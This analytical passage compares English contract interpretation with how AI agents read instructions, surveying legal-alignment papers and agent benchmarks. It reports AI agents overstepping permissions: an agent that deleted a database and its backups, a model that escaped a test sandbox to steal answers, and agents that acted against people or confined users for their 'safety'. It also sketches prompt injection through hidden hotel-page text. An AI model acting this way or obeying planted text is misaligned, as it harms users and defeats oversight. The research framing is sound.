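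In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey ways to use law in AI design, including adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide how AI systems reason. They draw on legal philosophers such as H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin and on American work about canons of interpretation. They list textual and purposive methods as options without choosing between them. A developer could follow their proposals and adopt an approach very different from that of Lord Hoffmann, who thought judges had been right to discard most of the old technical rules.

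Boeglin gives the most detailed account of reading instructions. He calls the task "divination", meaning the discovery of people's objectives and values from their words and actions. He takes his law from the American Restatements (influential summaries of case law), and the contract rules he cites are close to the English test. Under those rules, words normally have their prevailing meaning, but a reader considers all the circumstances and gives great weight to the parties' main purpose if it is apparent.

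An AI assistant, however, often resembles an agent, a person who acts on behalf of someone else (the principal). Under the Restatement of Agency, an agent may do only what he can reasonably infer the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done and the facts the agent knows or should know when he acts. If the agent ought to realise that an instruction can be read in conflicting ways, he must ordinarily ask before acting.

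Agency law does not let the agent substitute his own view of what is good for the principal. Boeglin accepts an exception for people with a diminished capacity to decide. Otherwise, the agent follows the principal's express instructions and apparent purpose, even if the principal's past behaviour suggests a different preference. Boeglin points to social media algorithms that treat clicks as evidence of what people want, and so may show gambling content to gambling addicts.

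Some contract rules work badly for instructions to AI. Boeglin mentions the rule that an ambiguous term is read against the party who drafted it. The user drafts the prompt, so an assistant that applied this rule would resolve every ambiguity against the person it works for.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies already ask their models for a kind of contextual interpretation, though they do not cite Lord Hoffmann. Anthropic tells its Claude models, in their January 2026 constitution, to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, while one who asks for help with an essay's flow probably does not want its content changed. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect preferences a user would take for granted, such as keeping to the programming language already in use, and to ask when a request is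 genuinely ambiguous.

OpenAI's Model Spec likewise directs the company's models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. It ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's rules above those of the businesses that build on its models, and theirs above the user's. In an ordinary contract, by contrast, neither party's words outrank the other's. Kolt and colleagues think the ranking still leaves hard questions about which value should prevail. They also complain that OpenAI explains a principle as broad as "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios.

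### A hotel in Speedway

Boeglin begins his article with a user who tells ChatGPT to "book a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana" on 30 May 2027. Speedway hosts the Indianapolis 500 motor race that day, and the highest-rated hotel with a vacancy charges $1,000. An equally rated hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis costs much less. The analysis below applies Lord Hoffmann's five principles to this request, which Boeglin does not do himself.

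Under the first principle, the assistant should give the request the meaning it would have to a sensible person who knew what both sides could reasonably have known when the user typed it. The date of the race counts as background because it is public. Earlier bookings count if the user made them through the same assistant. The user's dislike of racing fans counts only if the user has mentioned or shown it.

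The second principle allows any relevant background to be considered, and the race is the most relevant fact. It explains the price and suggests why somebody would name a small town on that date. A person going to the race has a good reason to stay in Speedway itself, so the background supports the literal meaning of "in Speedway". But it also raises a doubt about the date, since many spectators would want a bed for the night before the race.

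Lord Hoffmann's third principle would exclude the earlier conversation if it were treated like contract negotiations. The assistant should depart from English law on this point, because his practical reasons for the exclusion hardly apply. The assistant already has an exact record, so nobody needs to search for letters or argue about who said what. The user also has no opposing party, and so no reason to make remarks just to support a later argument. If the user said ten minutes earlier, "I'm visiting my sister and I can't stand motor racing", the assistant should take that into account when reading a later request.

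Lord Wilberforce's warning that positions shift during negotiations is still useful. A user who sets a $300 limit and later writes "forget the budget, just get the best" has changed the instruction, and the assistant should follow the later message.

The fourth principle separates what words mean from what a person means by them. "Best" could mean highest rated or best value, and a user who has always booked mid-priced rooms may mean best value. But no ordinary sense of "in Speedway" includes Indianapolis, so an assistant that booked a room in Indianapolis would be correcting the request.

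Under the fifth principle, people seldom make mistakes in language, and *Chartbrook* allows a correction only if it is clear both that something has gone wrong with the language and what the writer meant. The hotel request meets neither condition. A high price is not evidence of a slip, as *Arnold* illustrates. Even if the user had clearly not expected to pay $1,000, they might want the hotel in Indianapolis, a plainer one in Speedway, a different night or no trip at all. By contrast, if the user had typed "2017" while planning next year's race, both the mistake and the correction would be obvious, and the assistant could book for 2027.

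A judge who finds that the conditions fail must enforce the words. An assistant can settle the matter in seconds by asking, "The race has pushed the price to $1,000. Are you going to the race, or would Indianapolis do?" Boeglin notes that OpenAI built ChatGPT's agent to request permission before consequential actions, which he thinks sensible for now. But a user may be asleep or on a plane, and an assistant that checks every detail saves little work. Whether the assistant asks should therefore depend partly on the sum at stake. A $1,000 room justifies a question, but choosing which of two $90 rooms has the better view probably does not. If the user cannot reply and rooms are running out, the assistant might reserve one that the user can cancel without charge.

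### Where instructions differ from contracts

An AI system's ability to ask for clarification exposes a weakness in comparing it to a judge. A judge hears both sides after the event, with lawyers who research the background and challenge each other's readings. An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions to carry out tasks, usually hears from one person and acts before anyone has objected, so a misreading may already have had consequences by the time anyone disputes it.

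Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, defends the comparison by arguing that models act like judges, because they interpret language and choose between courses of action. A model extends the patterns in its training data to a new prompt, much as a judge extends the pattern of past decisions to a new case. This reasonably explains how the two kinds of decision resemble each other, but a model still has no opposing lawyer or court of appeal.

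Boeglin's more modest reply is that an AI system would use law only to guide its own conduct, not to settle disputes that bind other people, and so needs neither a judge's skill nor a court's procedures. The English cases give him some support. The landlord in *Mannai* had to decide what a misdated notice meant when it arrived, years before the House of Lords considered it. Lord Hoffmann's test is how such a recipient would understand the document, and an AI agent is in much the same position. Unlike the landlord, however, an AI agent may act on its reading by spending the money of the person who wrote the instructions.

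Another difficulty is that an instruction is not a bargain. Courts ignore a party's private intentions partly because the other side could not have known them and may have relied on the words. When a user asks an assistant to book a hotel, there is no such other side in the conversation. If the assistant learns what the user wants, it has no reason to follow what a stranger would have understood instead. Asking how a reasonable reader would understand the instruction is then a way to estimate the user's wishes, and the assistant should set that estimate aside when it has better evidence.

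Nay had an answer to part of this objection in *Law Informs Code* (2022). He argues that without a bargain, neither side has a strategic reason to withhold information or calculates whether to break the agreement for gain, but the standards courts use to fill gaps in contracts remain useful for telling an AI what to do. The argument is right about filling gaps, since the vase needs protecting whether or not the robot has bargained for anything, but it does not show that contract law is the best source for the test itself.

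Agency law looks like a better model than contract law, although Boeglin points out that the Restatement applies much the same rules of interpretation to both. Under Lord Hoffmann's test, the background is limited to what the parties could have known when they made the contract, whereas an agent must also consider what he knows when he acts. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book "the best hotel in Speedway" when the room costs $300, but the price is $1,000 by the time the assistant reaches the booking page. The words still mean the same thing, but a reasonable agent would doubt that the user still wanted the room. An agent also owes loyalty, so he may not choose a reading because it suits him. Boeglin's example is a room that would earn the developer a higher commission but suit the user less well.

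Not every AI system acts for the person typing. Boeglin describes a cosmetics company whose website let customers haggle with a chatbot over the price of lip liner. The bot works for the company, so a customer's messages to it are closer to one side of a negotiation, where the contract test fits well. Boeglin also thinks that a search engine's summary of holiday resorts, like a passer-by's recommendation, does not create an agency relationship. In his view, though, a system that negotiates a price and takes payment for a booking might owe the user an agent's duties.

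Private requests also differ from specifications, the standing documents that set out how an AI system should behave. A specification governs conversations with millions of people who know nothing about the circumstances in which it was written. English courts consider less background when strangers rely on a document, which suggests that an AI system should keep closer to the wording when it reads a specification than when it reads one user's message.

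*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares such documents to statutes and uses American law rather than Lord Hoffmann's approach. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was a robot operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger had reported a deadly epidemic and a lockdown. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the elevator for their own safety. It had interpreted "harm" to include the danger outside and given too little weight to the harm of confining them.

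The developer's training process can make such disagreements worse. He and colleagues examine a method in which a model judges answers against written principles, and the developer then uses its judgments to train a model. If the judging model reads "minimise harm" as physical harm in one case and includes hurt feelings in the next, the training signal is inconsistent. He and colleagues propose rewriting rules on which reasonable interpreters disagree and prescribing how a model should interpret the rest. In their trial on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations, both measures made a panel of model interpreters more consistent. Consistency helps people who cannot see the background, but a panel may agree on a bad reading.

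A closer reading of the words need not be a literal one. Under the absurdity doctrine, American courts may disregard or modify a badly drafted provision if it produces a result that no reasonable person could endorse. He and colleagues suggest a similar way to filter out unserious or harmful rules that people propose for an AI system. Anthropic asks Claude to choose the interpretation that makes its constitution most coherent, in light of the text and the company's explanations and broader intentions. Much of that background is in the published document, so outsiders can use it too. The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Sigma*, when it found the purpose of a security deed in the deed's own terms.

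In *BCCI v Ali*, Lord Hoffmann anticipated one danger of making exceptions to a rule, in a passage that Henderson and Bench-Capon quote. In his example, a warden stops a motorist in a park with a sign that reads "no cars allowed". The motorist gets the warden to admit that the sign does not forbid toy cars, and perhaps not police cars in an emergency. The motorist then argues that if the words cannot be taken literally, there is no reason to apply them to a green car. An AI system that finds a sensible exception to a rule in its specification could make the same mistake, ignoring the rule even where its purpose gives no reason for an exception.

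## Tests of whether AI models read instructions as people mean them

An AI system that applies a test like Lord Hoffmann's has to work out what the writer meant. Different models should reach the same meaning, or the result will depend on which model a person uses. An AI agent must then act on that meaning. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and models have done much better at working out meanings than at acting on them.

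### Recovering a missing clause

In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2023) proposed that courts use language models to estimate what the parties to a contract meant. (David Hoffman is an American law professor, not to be confused with Lord Hoffmann.) Their first example was insurance claims from Hurricane Katrina. A US appeals court had to decide whether an exclusion for "flood" applied to water from levees that had failed through human negligence. The court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises, and held that it did. Arbel and Hoffman had models convert the clause and various phrases into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then measured the distances between them. Phrases describing natural and man-made floods were both fairly close to the clause, while "flood caused by joy", included as a check, was farther away.

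This supported the court, but nobody could show that the parties had meant the same thing. Critics objected that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, responded by hiding a clause in each of several signed contracts and asking readers to predict what it provided, so that the answers could be checked against the real clause. In one imagined dispute, a rapper cancelled a show after a fall, and the agency that had booked it wanted its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission even if the show never happened, unless the agency's gross negligence was to blame. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose from four answers. The other two disputes concerned a lawyer's fee after the client settled alone, and bottles that a tea company had forecast it would need but then refused to take.

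Members of the public chose correctly 55% of the time, lawyers and judges nearly 60%, and six leading models 88%, compared with 25% for guessing. English lawyers would call this exercise implying a term. Lord Hoffmann treated implying terms as part of interpretation in a 2009 appeal from Belize, but the Supreme Court later separated the two tasks.

To test how far the models relied on the contract itself, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote each one to favour the other side. Accuracy fell to 60%, compared with 68% when the models saw only the contract's title. Without the contract's text, the models did as well as with it on the lawyer's fee and the bottles, but barely better than chance on the rapper's contract. A larger test on 119 recent commercial contracts showed the same pattern. Models recovered 94% of the hidden clauses that followed the usual legal or market rule, and 60% of those that reversed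 it.

So the models were partly reading the contract and partly assuming that it resembled others. A reasonable reader does this too, because the background includes what such deals usually contain. But people also make odd bargains, like the chalet leases in *Arnold*, and a model that expects the normal term may substitute it, without saying so, for an unusual one that a court would enforce. The bottle contract shows how this can happen. Arbel and Hoffman asked the models that had got the main question right what price the bottle maker could charge. None of the 84 runs gave the right answer, and 81 chose the contract price, which appeared prominently in section 1.

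The wording of a question also affects models' answers. Jonathan Choi, another law professor, concluded that models' legal judgments are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model", and Brandon Waldon and colleagues also warn against relying on models for legal interpretation. Arbel and Hoffman shuffled the order of the answers and found that different models still mostly agreed. But when they asked about each dispute twice, once whether one party should win and once whether the other should, the two answers were consistent only about 85% of the time, although a reasonable reader's view of a contract should not depend on which party the question names first.

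### Five judges and 56 rules

Inconsistent readings matter most for a specification. To measure them, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a much shorter list of principles than the current one, and had each of five openly available models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the judges agree and rises as they split more evenly. If *p* is the share of judges who give a particular verdict, the formula is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, added up over the possible verdicts. Suppose three judges say that a reply complies and two say it does not:

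H = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.97

A split of four to one gives about 0.72. With two possible verdicts the maximum is 1, for an even split.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The share was above 85% for a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to a reply about, for example, mending a bicycle.

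He and colleagues then had judges apply 12 interpretive strategies from American law to the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations. One strategy was a narrow reading close to the text, one was a broad reading guided by purpose, and the other ten came from canons of interpretation. Judges given no strategy disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five rules. How much a strategy helped depended on the rule. Many reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

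The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. He and colleagues had a single judge model apply each of the 12 strategies in turn, as a stand-in for 12 readers. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement. In a second version, they trained the smaller model with rewards for producing agreement and staying close to the original text. "Minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. All five rewritten rules ended below 0.1.

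Seven people checked the rewritten rules, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the versions the researchers selected. But one change looks substantial. The original rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty, while the new one forbids it to "promote or condone" them. A cake recipe clearly satisfies the second rule, but readers could argue about whether it satisfies the first. So some of the increase in agreement probably came from making the rule easier to obey, and a rule-writer who wanted the model to speak out against cruelty would have lost that requirement.

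He and his colleagues accept that consistent readings of a rule may not match what its author meant. The contract tests also show this, because all six models missed the same five of the 119 hidden clauses, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer.

### Acting on unclear instructions

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks, such as setting the access permissions on a folder. Each task came in a complete version and six others, in which the goal, the context or the limits on what the agent could do were vague or missing. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for 20,160 runs in total. With complete instructions, agents finished 77% of the tasks and kept within the limits in almost 99% of runs. When the instructions left out the limits, agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks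 but kept within the limits in only 4.7% of runs.

That last figure sounds worse than it is, because Huang and colleagues scored the agents against limits that nobody had told them about. A sensible assistant might guess that it should leave stored passwords alone, but it could not guess every restriction. The runs with vague limits are fairer evidence, since the agents had some sign that a limit existed. In those runs, they kept within the limit 47% of the time. Even then, the wording could be misleading, as in one scheduling task that prohibited clearly secret material but described the tools for reading people's profiles as resources for the job.

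*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle an unclear target, using 32 versions of each of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a program's code. When the instruction named the exact item and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 68% of the time. When the instruction said something like "the old one" and several items fitted, the rate fell to 9%, and three-quarters of the actions affected a wrong item. A court that followed *Chartbrook* would refuse to guess the meaning, but these agents still acted in about 60% of the runs with the vaguest targets.

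The possible damage hardly affected whether the agents acted. They went ahead in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64% when it would spread to shared systems and be irreversible. They asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and harness. They asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not reliably so as the stakes rose. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, whereas danger does not. The researchers had switched off the usual requests for confirmation, and two of their three models were small, so people who supervise stronger agents should see fewer of these errors.

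Asking more questions would help agents with some gaps in their instructions more than others. Nobody answered the agents' questions in *AM-Bench*, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answers by substituting results from runs with complete instructions. They estimated that answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the limits were missing. The agents rarely asked about limits, probably because they could keep working without them.

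Simply telling a model to ask for clarification does not solve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models then either questioned every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. They instead trained a model with two rewards, one based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer and the other on whether the request was ambiguous. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, warns that needless questions waste the user's effort and can fill the model's working context with irrelevant material. Some newer benchmarks penalise such questions. One of them, HiL-Bench, also penalises agents for failing to ask when they should (*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, 2026).

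### The genie coefficient

In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan propose a measure very close to Lord Hoffmann's test, though they do not mention him. They would check whether an agent did "what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean". They have two kinds of failure in mind. An agent asked for coffee might buy a coffee plantation, which fits the words but not the request. Or an agent might book the right flight by breaking into the airline's database.

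Testers would build each test around a tempting choice that fits the words of the instruction but that a reasonable person would reject. They could also put the same request in several settings, each with a different sensible response. The agents would work in a sealed copy of a real system, with tools they could misuse and some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Scores would reflect an agent's worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. Agents would also lose marks for stalling or asking endless questions, since otherwise an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score.

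Schneier and Raghavan have not published any scores. Scoring would need human judges, and the *Chartbrook* litigation shows how far reasonable people can differ. A benchmark limited to cases like the coffee plantation, on which almost everyone agrees, would reveal little about how an agent handles a $1,000 hotel room.

In *AIs as Modern Genies* (September 2026), Schneier and Raghavan describe three incidents from that year. In April, an agent on a routine task deleted a company's database and all its backups. This appears to be the PocketOS case. According to Ji and colleagues, the agent in that case was reportedly working on a test copy of the system and then changed the live one. In July, an OpenAI model that was supposed to take a hacking test in isolation got onto the internet and broke into another company to steal the answers. In a case reported in August, an agent got someone into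 a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

Schneier and Raghavan conclude that AI does not yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. The contract tests suggest this is too strong. A model that can predict a hidden commission clause can probably also predict that a gym member does not want other people thrown out of the class. In these cases, the agent may have understood the request but not acted on that understanding.

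The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected another case in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in a routine cybersecurity test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Better interpretation will not prevent the harm if an agent understands what people want and oversteps anyway.

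### Excuses and planted text

Contextual interpretation also creates risks that literalism reduces, such as an agent using a person's supposed intentions to excuse exceeding its permissions. Suppose a user allows an agent to edit files in one folder to fix a program, and the agent finds the fault in another folder. It can reason that the user obviously wants the program to work and so would want it to edit the second folder too. On a literal reading, this argument fails because the permission covers only the first folder.

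Models may be prone to this sort of reasoning. He and colleagues compared the verdicts that five AI judges gave without guidance with those they gave under narrow and broad readings. On average, all five judges' unguided verdicts were closer to their broad-reading verdicts, especially for a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity. They suggest that such a vague principle could lead a model to act against individual users for humanity's sake. As a possible example, they cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for conduct it judged "egregiously immoral", although they say it is hard to prove that a principle caused this.

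Developers could reduce the danger by letting context narrow a permission but not widen it. An agent with permission to delete old files should infer that this does not include the only copy of the accounts. It should go into another folder only if the user's words allow it or it gets fresh approval. A permission would then be a condition that the agent must meet whatever it believes the user wants, like the blue-paper requirement Lord Hoffmann imagined in *Mannai*. Ji and colleagues would enforce the most important conditions outside the model, by having the operating system intercept destructive commands and require a person's approval. This would also stop an agent that knew an act was harmful and tried it anyway.

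The other risk comes from outsiders. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text where an AI system will read it, such as a web page or an email, so that the system mistakes it for an instruction. Schneier and Raghavan leave these attacks out of the genie coefficient because a third party has tricked the agent, which has not misread its user. But contextual interpretation also lets an attacker influence the system with text that passes as background and gives no order. Suppose the page for the $1,000 hotel in Speedway contained hidden text saying that race visitors never object to the price and that this guest had already approved the room. A contextual reader might treat that text as evidence of what the user wanted, while a literal reader would have little reason to consider it.

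Lord Hoffmann's limit on background deals with part of this problem, because it admits only what was reasonably available to both parties. The user could not reasonably have known about text hidden in a page that only the agent had opened, so the agent should ignore that text when working out what the request meant. The same applies to a stranger's message that arrives after the user has given the instruction.

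The limit gives less protection against text in plain sight. The legal test depends on whether the parties could have known of something, and an attacker can arrange that by posting a false review on a public website or adding a misleading line to a document that the user shares with colleagues. An agent usually has no opposing party to challenge doubtful background, so it needs a further rule about who wrote the text. A web page may be evidence of a hotel's price, but only the user, or someone with authority over the agent, can say what the user has approved.

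Even a rule that limits the agent to background it shares with its user does not protect it from false facts. An agent has to use some information its user has not seen, such as today's room prices. If a web page falsely lists the cheaper hotel as closed, the agent may understand the request perfectly and still book the wrong room. The falsehood need not come from an attacker. Anthropic describes four incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The rule could not have helped in those cases, because the testers and Claude shared the false belief.
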